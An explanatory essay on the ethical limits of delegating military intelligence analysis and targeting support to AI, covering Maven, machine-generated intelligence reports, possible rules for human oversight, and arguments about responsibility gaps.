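# Ethical limits on delegating military intelligence analysis to AI

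## What intelligence analysts do and where AI is used

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what an adversary has, what it is doing and what it will probably do next, so that commanders and governments can act on the answer. Its central task is intelligence analysis, which means turning collected information into a judgment about what is true, what it means or what will happen. Since 2017 the US armed forces have used artificial intelligence for a growing share of the work that surrounds analysis. Software now searches imagery, merges reports from different sensors, drafts text and sometimes issues products without human involvement. People disagree about whether some of this work should stay closed to AI permanently, and the answer depends a good deal on the task, the kind of software and what a person still does before anyone acts on the result.

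### From a question to a report

In the 2013 edition of their intelligence doctrine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish data, information and intelligence. A sensor yields data, which becomes information when processing makes it legible. Information becomes intelligence when an analyst compares it with other information and draws a conclusion, usually about the future. The Joint Chiefs divide the process into six kinds of activity: staff plan and direct the work, collect data, process it into usable form, analyse it and write up the result, deliver that to the people who need it, and review how well it served them. The 2022 edition kept the same six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). British officers learn a four-step version (direction, collection, processing and dissemination), which appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence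 and Security Support to Joint Operations*.

Intelligence work starts with a commander's question, such as this one from American doctrine: will the enemy attack within the next 72 hours? No sensor can observe the answer, so the staff break the question into smaller ones that sensors can help with, such as where the armoured division is, whether the corps artillery has moved forward, and whether ground crews are loading bombs onto aircraft at the forward airfields. An analyst writes from existing files if they hold the answers; otherwise, a collection manager tasks a satellite, a drone, a listening post or a human source.

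Suppose a satellite passes over the border and sends down its data. Processing turns the data into an image, and an imagery analyst marks eleven long-barrelled vehicles at the edge of a wood that was empty on Tuesday. The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors and sources into one picture. An intercepted transmission places an artillery regiment's radio near the same wood, but an informant reported a week ago that the regiment's guns were under repair forty kilometres away, so somebody has to decide which report to believe.

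Analysts also have to judge why the guns are there. They could be there for an attack or an exercise, or they could be decoys. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to keep possible deception in mind and to test their conclusions by several methods, such as having a colleague argue the opposite case. The final product is called finished intelligence, an assessment that analysts have evaluated and written up for a commander or policymaker.

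Staffs usually skip some of these steps or do several at once, and an urgent sighting may reach the commander before any analyst has compared it with other sources. Software that labels images early in the process can therefore influence a decision without any analysis in between.

### What a finished assessment must contain

US intelligence agencies write to a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The National Intelligence University traces the directive to failures over the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, whose drafters stated their confidence without explaining it. Congress ordered reviews of analytic quality in 2004, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

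The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards of tradecraft. Analysts must describe their sources and the quality of those sources, including their age, access, motives and the chance of deception. They must distinguish assumptions from the underlying information and from judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations and name the evidence that would make an alternative more or less likely.

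The rules for expressing uncertainty are the most exact. They distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event such as an attack is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. To express likelihood, they must use one of two fixed sets of terms.

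| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts assessing the guns in the wood might then conclude that an attack within 72 hours is likely. They have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one image and one intercept, and an informant contradicts both. They are also assuming that the guns are real. The main alternative explanation is an exercise, which would be less plausible if ammunition lorries arrived.

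The other standards cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and the use of visual material. Under the accuracy standard, analysts may not avoid a hard judgment just to lower the risk of being wrong. Agencies also apply the standards to past reports. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised for falling short of the standards, after an advisory board reviewed hundreds of reports from the previous decade.

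### From a report to a strike

Intelligence staffs describe the enemy and also help to attack it. The Congressional Research Service says their duties include identifying and nominating objectives, supporting strikes and assessing the damage afterwards. Nominating a target means putting forward a person, object or place as a possible target. Intelligence agencies then vet the target, checking that it is what the nomination claims. The commander then validates it, confirming that it is a valid target and that hitting it serves the military objective. Staff enter validated targets on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if a strike needs special conditions. A separate no-strike list holds whatever the law of war, national policy or the rules of engagement protect.

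This work is part of a larger cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach in six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, matching weapons to them, the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Analysts do much of the work in the second and last phases. For targets that appear without warning, the Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine (2018) has a faster sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage. Positive identification comes at the "fix" step, as Italy pointed out in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016). In a fast-moving case, the judgment that a target is the enemy may therefore come only minutes before the attack.

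Three rules of the law of war govern the decision to attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, giving warning, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A commander needs intelligence to follow any of these rules, because someone has to identify the target, determine how many people are in the building, and estimate how much its loss would weaken the enemy.

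### The kinds of software

"AI" covers several different things here, and the guns in the wood help to tell them apart.

An image classifier is a program that engineers train on many labelled pictures until it can label new ones. Given the satellite image, it might draw a box around each vehicle and attach a label such as "howitzer, 0.91". The number reflects how well the pixels match the patterns the program learned in training. Only testing under similar conditions can show how often a label with that score is right. The score is therefore different from the percentages in Directive 203, although it looks like one, and it gives no information about what the howitzer is there to do.

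Other systems score people or places by how closely they resemble known cases. Engineers give the software records such as the phone contacts and movements of known fighters, and it rates everyone else by their similarity to those fighters. Lavender, which Israeli forces used in Gaza, is the best-known example. A similar system could rate every wooded area along the border as a possible firing position.

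A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, based on patterns in a large body of writing. It can summarize forty reports about a regiment in one paragraph, translate an intercepted message or draft an assessment. It can also produce a fluent sentence that none of the reports supports.

An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to plan its own steps, use tools and decide when to ask a person. Given the commander's question, an agent might search the image archive, query the intercept database, request another satellite pass and write up the answer, with an analyst checking its work at the end or along the way.

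A human is "in the loop" when the system needs a person's approval before it can take the next step, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The most widely used American system, the Maven Smart System, combines several of these kinds of software. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has published a detailed account of the system, *What Is Maven Smart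 System, and What Does It Do?*

Maven first fuses data from many sources onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Computer-vision models search the satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label and selects the target, and the software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this process used to take eight or nine separate systems.

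Maven's language model was added later, through Palantir's connections to outside models. Throughout the fighting in Iran, that model was Anthropic's Claude. Just before the war began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after a dispute over contract terms. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out courses of action. They can also pick out patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir supplies tools for querying documents and building assistants that can use other software. CSIS drew much of this from company documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how officers used them in the war.

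The war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, and in its first 24 hours US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Klare also records the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day.

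It is less clear how much of this Claude did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, and says Maven is "not best conceived" as an AI targeting system. Both accounts can be true, because the Post's claim concerns Maven as a whole, and Maven could find objects and rank weapons before it had a language model.

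Nearly all the public figures on Maven measure speed, volume or staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for example, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. None of these figures measures how often Maven's labels or recommendations were correct.

### Products made wholly by machine

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, runs its own branch of Maven to detect objects. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that this branch had over 30,000 users and that automated tools did about 30 percent of the agency's basic analytic work. Military commands had reported to the agency that detecting an object of interest took up to 80 percent less time in some cases. The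 agency's director, Bredenkamp, expects the volume of incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which will increase the pressure to automate.

Some of the agency's output already reaches readers without passing through an analyst. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard border for such products that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent the product out. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions.

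The CIA has moved in the same direction, though accounts differ on how far. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no person was involved. Defense One's account of the speech does not include that claim, so NGA's labelled products are firmer evidence that intelligence produced entirely by machines is in circulation.

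Ellis plans to involve AI more directly in analysis. AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, the conclusions at the head of an assessment, and check drafts against the tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, but said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

In a May 2026 speech, Bredenkamp said she wants NGA to be an "AI first organization" in which people stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). Whitworth was more specific the year before, naming targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as work in which a person may need to double-check the model.

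## What it means to rule out automating a task

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's labels and its plan to keep people in the loop both limit AI, but neither closes a task to it. People who call for limits on AI in intelligence work may have any of these five rules in mind:

- Exclusion: AI may not perform any part of the task.
- Assistance only: AI may find and arrange evidence, but a person must answer the question.
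- Approval: AI may answer the question if a person accepts the answer before anyone uses it.
- Testing and supervision: AI may answer the question if engineers have tested it for that use and someone monitors its performance.
- Disclosure: AI may answer the question if readers know that a machine produced the answer.

Only exclusion keeps AI out of a task altogether. The "assistance only" limit lets AI support a person but rules out delegation, which means letting a system's output settle a question that a person would otherwise have to settle. The other three are conditional limits, which permit delegation as long as somebody maintains the stated safeguard.

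### One building under five rules

Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies the ground floor of a four-storey building in a town. Before deciding on a strike, the commander wants to know whether civilians are inside, partly because their presence affects whether the attack would be proportionate. Her staff have twenty hours of drone video, a record of the mobile phones near the building, and a week-old report from an informant that two families live upstairs.

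If automating the task is ruled out, analysts watch the video themselves, count the people going in and out, and compare the count with the phone record and the informant's report. Two analysts would need ten hours to watch all the video once, so the commander may have to wait or settle for a review of only a sample of it.

Under an assistance-only rule, software may mark every frame in which a person appears and list the phones that stay in the building overnight. An analyst then decides whether those people are civilians, whether they have left, and whether the sensors missed anyone. Under an approval rule, the software produces the finding that the building is empty, perhaps with a probability of 0.94, and the analyst accepts or rejects it.

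Under a rule requiring testing and supervision, nobody has to review that particular estimate. Engineers have already tested the system on buildings whose occupants they knew, and a supervisor watches its results across the town and can stop it. Under a disclosure rule, the estimate goes straight to the commander with a label, and she decides whether to ask for more.

A rule that lets a machine assist an analyst is easily confused with one that lets it decide subject to the analyst's approval. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) argue that a machine may "make" even a decision governed by the law of war, provided that it does not act without human approval. They consider the approved decision a human one and the machine only a decision aid. That may correctly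 describe who is accountable, but the analyst's work is quite different under the two rules.

*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a case from Iraq that illustrates the difference. Some units used software to choose the safest convoy routes based on records of past attacks. It recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so the data showed no recent attacks and the road looked safe. An officer asked to approve the route would have seen a good recommendation, but one working through the records might have noticed that the road had no traffic. Software could misjudge the building in the same way, because a flat can look empty when the family inside has dead phones and stays away from the windows.

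### Reasons that lapse and reasons that do not

Some reasons for a limit are contingent, meaning that they depend on facts about present systems. The software may make too many mistakes, nobody may be able to tell how it reached its answer, or nobody may have tested it in similar conditions. If those facts change, these reasons no longer apply. A principled reason is that a person ought to make the judgment, no matter how well a machine could make it.

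One way to tell them apart is to imagine software that is always right about the building and ask whether any objection remains. Pfaff, who teaches ethics and strategy at the US Army War College, considers a similar case in a courtroom. Engineers might build a machine that takes in more evidence than any judge, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. Pfaff thinks it seems wrong to subject people to such a verdict even if it is correct, and that the same worry applies to machine decisions about civilians' lives.

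He still concludes that military AI is not wrong in itself. He thinks a person who makes the decision to kill, or who acts on the software's output, can still show respect for those affected. If the software also makes attacks more precise without putting anyone at greater risk, using it can be a way of acting for their sake. He treats the remaining dangers, such as misplaced trust in the machine, as hazards that armed forces can manage. So someone can take a principled objection seriously and still conclude that the limits should be conditional.

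In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that the question is partly empirical and depends on how computers perform and what effects they have. He made an exception for human values and goals, which he thought computers should never choose. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this exception is impossible to maintain because values are part of how computers make decisions.

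The example of the building supports that objection. Somebody has to decide how high the probability that a building is empty must be before the software reports it as empty. If the software's probabilities are accurate and the threshold is 90 percent, up to one in ten of the buildings it reports as empty will have people inside. Raising the threshold to 99 percent cuts that to at most one in a hundred, but the software will treat many more empty buildings as possibly occupied. The choice is partly about how much risk to impose on civilians. Stumborg and colleagues want buyers and commanders to check that a person can set such a threshold. But engineers already made a similar choice during training, when they decided how heavily to penalise the software for missing a person compared with detecting one who was not there. Moor's exception therefore cannot exclude all software with values built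 into it, though it could still require people to make the choices openly.

A permanent limit on automating a task needs a reason based either on principle or on circumstances that nobody can foresee changing. Nuclear war may provide the second kind of reason, because there is no training data for fighting one, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out.

How strict a limit should be is a separate question from how long it should last. A contingent reason can justify a complete exclusion today, with an end date or a condition for lifting it, while a principled reason can support a milder rule that is permanent. If a person ought to judge whether the two families are at home, software should not settle the question, but it could still be allowed to mark the frame in which someone carries shopping upstairs. Excluding that help too requires the further claim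 that analysts who receive it will stop judging for themselves. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people behave, and better training or a different screen design might change their behaviour. The argument from human judgment therefore supports a permanent ban on delegation more directly than a permanent ban on AI.

### Separating one task from the next

Even a well-justified ban on automating a task is unworkable unless people can distinguish that task from similar ones, someone can detect violations, and the rule states which type of system it covers.

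The CNA study offers a way to divide up the work. Stumborg and colleagues collected 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents written by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on, they had 565 questions, most of them answerable with yes or no. They sorted these under 13 "dimensions", including legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, the adequacy of testing, and the presence of legally protected people.

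The study treats autonomy as a spectrum and examines whether commanders can adjust it separately for each function. For example, an operator might take over the use of force while the machine continues to navigate. The study also divides an operation into eleven phases: search, detection, tracking, identification, cueing, prioritization, selection, engagement timing, terminal guidance, engagement, and battle damage assessment. Other divisions would work equally well, according to the study, as long as everyone involved uses the same one.

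Estimating whether civilians are in the building spans two of these phases, detection (finding warm bodies in the video) and identification (deciding whether they are civilians). A rule against using AI for identification would still allow it in detection, and if the software misses a child asleep under a blanket, no analyst will get the chance to identify her. A rule meant to reserve the whole estimate for people therefore has to cover detection as well.

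Stumborg and colleagues call the 565 questions considerations. None of them prohibits automating a task, and a commander who cannot remove a risk may accept it. The study is more useful for writing precise conditions for automation than for deciding which tasks to rule out.

The line between processing intelligence and nominating targets is also hard to draw. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, find nomination more troubling because it can let people hand over the choice of who might live or die. They add in a footnote that both kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes, and only the significance of the output differs. If software mistakes a baker's van for a rocket launcher, the error may put a wrong symbol on a map when the system only processes intelligence, but may get the baker killed when it nominates targets. The line is also easy to cross. Palantir's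 MetaConstellation, a platform for combining sensor data, can notify users when certain conditions are met, and Wood and colleagues think this makes it likely to contribute to strikes. A rule that bans automated nomination but allows automated detection would have to specify what a person must do before a detection becomes a target.

### Detecting a breach

Diplomats have argued for years over whether weapons need "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control". Stumborg and colleagues take no side, partly because neither phrase has an agreed definition: "We cannot measure appropriateness or meaningfulness." Instead, they propose detailed logs of what the sensors picked up, what the operator did, how the system processed the data and what happened afterwards. They concede that this would be difficult for some equipment, such as disposable drones.

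Logs would help more with some of the five rules than with others. Under an exclusion, an auditor could check whether anyone had run the software on the video of the building. Disclosure is even easier to check, because a product either has its label or doesn't, although the auditor needs to know which products came from a machine. The assistance-only rule fits the principled argument best but is among the hardest to enforce. The log might show that an analyst spent six minutes on the marked frames before writing "no civilians present", but not whether she had weighed the evidence or taken an absence of marks as the answer. Her unit could have her watch part of the video and record an estimate before she sees any marks. This would at least show when she had made no judgment of her own, but it would take some of the time the software was meant to save.

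### Naming the type of system

A rule that "AI" may not estimate whether civilians are present would be hard to apply, because it might cover a language model that writes the estimate, a detector that finds people in thermal video, or a program that translates an informant's report. Wood and colleagues define AI as able to learn from data and improve its own behaviour, among other things. Under that definition, the rule might allow a program that counts hot spots by a fixed formula, even if it is worse at the job than a trained detector.

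Wood and colleagues argue more broadly that objections to one system often do not apply to another. Clearview AI offers facial recognition, which raises concerns about false matches and bias based on appearance. Primer sells software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech, where the more likely problem is that the system flags a harmless local expression as suspicious. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER uses a language model mainly to find policy documents, which avoids many of the problems of having a model write text. A regulator who treats all of these as "AI" may forbid something useful or overlook the danger in a particular product. Wood and colleagues want debates to avoid the word as far as possible and name the system and its use instead. They deliberately set aside most of the context in which systems are deployed, but acknowledge that it usually matters more than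 the system itself. A rule therefore has to specify both the type of system and the task.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, proposes a limit based on the type of system. She would bar generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, and she does not consider it ready even as an assistive tool. She would still allow other neural networks, such as image classifiers, under human supervision. Her main reason is that generative models hallucinate, or produce fabricated answers, and nobody can predict when. She adds that human supervision would not solve the problem, because a stream of false information under time pressure would overwhelm supervisors and encourage them to follow the machine.

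Much of her evidence is old. She cites tests in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 percent of attempts and hallucinated in 28.6 percent of cases in scientific writing. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. Her demand for a way to predict errors does not depend on these figures, because even a rare mistake can kill people if nobody knows when to expect it.

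The proposal defines the type of system more clearly than the task. One of Cummings's examples is a plant in Iraq that American forces bombed in 1991, although a sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decided on the attack needed to know what the plant had produced, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and whether they had put up the sign to deceive. Intelligence analysts answer such questions, and a language model could do so in a written assessment without being connected to any weapon. Cummings writes of "weapon control" but also says that generative AI should not "influence" a weapon's direction in any form. A narrow reading would allow a language model to assess the factory or estimate who is in the building, while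 a broad reading would prohibit both. Under either reading, a ban on generative AI would not cover scoring systems such as Lavender.

Cummings would also make the ban temporary, lifting it once researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities. Her reasons therefore rest on conditions that could change. She recognises that developers probably cannot bring these systems to maturity through simulation alone, but that the systems are too unreliable to try out in battle. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026), she again calls for physical test ranges and warns that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. Without such ranges, the ban could last indefinitely because nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift it.

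## The argument that someone must answer for an assessment

Cummings's case for a ban would weaken if engineers learned to predict when generative models fail. Some philosophers offer a reason that might outlast such progress: when people die in war, somebody must be able to answer for it, and the use of software may leave nobody who fairly can. Applied to intelligence analysis, the argument runs like this:

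1. When an act of war does grave harm, some person must be able to answer for it fairly.
2. People can fairly answer for an act only if they had knowledge of its grounds, and control over them.
3. When software settles an analytic question, nobody has that knowledge or control.
4. Armed forces may therefore not delegate analysis on which killing depends.

A harm for which nobody can fairly answer, because a machine's behaviour stands between people and the outcome, is called a responsibility gap.

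### Learning machines and killer robots

Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which asks who should answer for machines that learn. He argues that with ordinary devices, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because a manufacturer who specifies what a device will do hands control of it to the user. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning in use has no such manual. Neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias thought society could not give up these machines, so he wanted moral practice and the law to change instead.

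*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) uses the gap to argue for prohibition. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they cannot control a machine they built to make its own choices. The commander could be held responsible, as an artillery officer is for stray shells, but this becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but understands too little to bear the blame. Using such a weapon therefore wrongs either its victims or the officer who is blamed for something she could not control.

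### When software supplies a belief

When software analyzes intelligence, a person still reads the assessment and decides whether to attack. Sparrow doubted that this is enough to make someone responsible for a mistake. He described a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar and displays each aircraft as friendly or enemy. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether the pilot is still responsible.

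Matthias has a similar example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, used where no senior pathologist is available. Matthias points out that if there were a doctor to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Armed forces do have analysts, but not enough to redo the work behind 340 targets a day, the rate in the Iran war.

The problem is still different from the one with weapons. A commander who reads an assessment keeps control, because she can refuse to act on it or ask for more, but she may not know whether it is true. If she acts reasonably on a false report, she usually has an excuse. If a human analyst wrote the report, we can then ask whether he was careless or an informant lied to him. If software wrote it, the software cannot answer for the error, and nobody else is responsible unless someone was at fault in building, buying or using it.

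This also makes the argument depend more on how good the software is. Sparrow's argument applies even to reliable weapons. He thought a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb, but nobody would control the child. A commander with strong evidence that a source is nearly always right, however, has a good reason to believe it, even if she cannot follow its reasoning. Testing can therefore give her some of the knowledge she would otherwise lack.

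### Whether every death needs someone to answer for it

Sparrow gives several reasons for demanding that someone be responsible. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war also need somebody to apply to, since no court can try a war crime without a defendant.

He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. His principle rules out only those means of war that typically leave nobody responsible. Matthias similarly holds that nobody is at fault when a technician loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and that society bears the loss. An occasional false assessment for which nobody is to blame would therefore not justify a prohibition. Supporters of a prohibition would have to show that such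 cases are typical of the software, and neither philosopher tries to measure how often they occur.

A person of sufficiently high standing could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever autonomous systems do, which Champagne and Tonkens call a "blank check" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A defence minister, for example, might accept responsibility for every assessment that a system drafts. This partly meets Sparrow's demand that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", and a volunteer has less reason to complain of unfair treatment. But a minister who never saw the assessment cannot tell the relatives why anyone believed it. The promise is also worth little unless the minister can change how officers use the system and has something to lose if it fails.

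*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. A critic can also ask what kind of choice the machine makes. Sparrow needs a choice real enough to excuse the programmers but not real enough to make the machine responsible. His example of child soldiers suggests that humans, at least, can make such choices. The description fits an image classifier poorly, and Sparrow himself compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray. An LLM agent that decides which archives to search and which reports to leave out comes closer to what he had in mind.

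### The reply from command responsibility

Commanders already answer for reports they cannot check. A general cannot cross the border to see whether an informant is telling the truth. If she could fairly answer only for what she had verified herself, she could answer for almost nothing in war. The requirement that a person know the grounds for her act must therefore be weaker than it first appears.

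Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), bases a full defence of military AI on this point. A US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision still loses her command, because her job includes building a crew that can act responsibly without her. Filler holds that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from firing on an unverified report, and that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's choices, deliberate or negligent. Filler rejects the objection that software is opaque, because human decisions under stress are opaque too and software can keep a better record of the factors it used.

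The strongest form of the reply is that the commander exercises control earlier, when she decides which tasks to give the software, what limits to set and how much testing to require. Filler expects her to have "epistemic competence", meaning that she can explain when, why and under what conditions the system is reliable. Without it, she has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to the system. A commander with this competence can fairly answer for relying on the software, even if she could not have caught the particular error. Developers answer for foreseeable design faults, operators for using the system sensibly in context, and states for the rules.

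Matthias would not accept this. He says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance does not help to decide who is responsible when one goes wrong. This is the main point of disagreement. A gunnery officer cannot predict where each shell will land, but she knows how widely they scatter, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for firing near a village. The same can hold for software if somebody has measured its errors in similar conditions. The public figures on Maven include no such measurement.

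Filler's standard therefore forbids the use of any system that people cannot reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it. Filler opposes a general ban on military AI, but an army that followed this standard might have to stop using much of its software.

Whether the law could punish anyone is a separate question. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want to apply command responsibility to the use of AI in selecting targets. An honest mistake may still fall short of a war crime. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) says that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires wilfulness, while Article 92 of the US military code requires only that someone culpably neglected a legal duty.

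### Blame that falls on the wrong person

Naming a responsible person in advance also carries a danger, because that person may be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators take the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

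One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

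Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and one of the pilots raised the nose too far. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although an autopilot does most of the flying.

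Like the operators at Three Mile Island, an analyst who approves a machine's assessments has to judge a situation from readings that other people chose. Elish limits her idea to public blame, not legal liability, and gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer.

Her cases do not show a responsibility gap, however, because in both of them other people had knowledge and control. The managers at Three Mile Island had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Airbus knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Yet much of the blame went to whoever was nearest. That is a serious objection to any rule that merely requires an officer's signature, but a weaker one to Filler, who also wants developers, senior commanders and states to answer for their share.

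### Five people and one false judgment

Suppose an LLM agent searches the intelligence reports on a warehouse near a port and, citing five of them, drafts this sentence: "We judge with high confidence that the enemy is storing drone engines in the warehouse." An analyst signs the draft, her supervisor releases it, and a commander orders a strike that kills nine night workers. The warehouse held no engines, and investigators find that three of the five reports repeat a single informant's story, so the evidence did not justify "high confidence".

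| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | What the draft said and which reports it cited, but not that three had the same origin | She could have traced the reports to their origins, which takes two hours. She had ten minutes. |
| Supervisor | That analysts had ten minutes for each draft | He could have lowered the quota or required a source check before any strike. |
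| Commander | The judgment, its confidence level and the fact that a machine drafted it | She could have delayed the strike and asked what the confidence rested on. |
| Developer | From tests, that the agent sometimes counts repeated reports as separate evidence | The company could have fixed the fault or warned users about it. |
| Procurement official | That testers had checked the agent's summaries but not its confidence levels | He could have required the missing test or refused to buy the system. |

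None of these people knew that the judgment was false, but each could have made the error less likely, so there is no gap in responsibility. The analyst is the easiest to blame because she signed, but her supervisor had given her no time to do the work her signature implied. He and the procurement official arguably bear more of the responsibility than she does, as does the developer if it knew about the fault and did not disclose it. Lawfare argues that private companies should not be expected to guard against the misuse of military AI. That is a fair point about how officers use a product, but it does not excuse a company for hiding a defect.

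The analyst would also have needed the skills to make good use of the software's assessments, recognise the limits of its data and methods, and find other sources to cover its blind spots. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, draw on earlier research to list these skills. They recommend that agencies choose interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, and suggest that outside parties could do some of the checking if analysts are short of time.

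Now suppose everyone did their job well. The five reports are independent, the analyst read them all, and the agent passed realistic tests. But among 3,000 other items, the agent passed over a report that the enemy had moved the engines out a week earlier. Nobody, including the developer, can tell why. Bellaby (2024) observes in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* that how such a system reaches its answer is often too complex for developers or users to trace.

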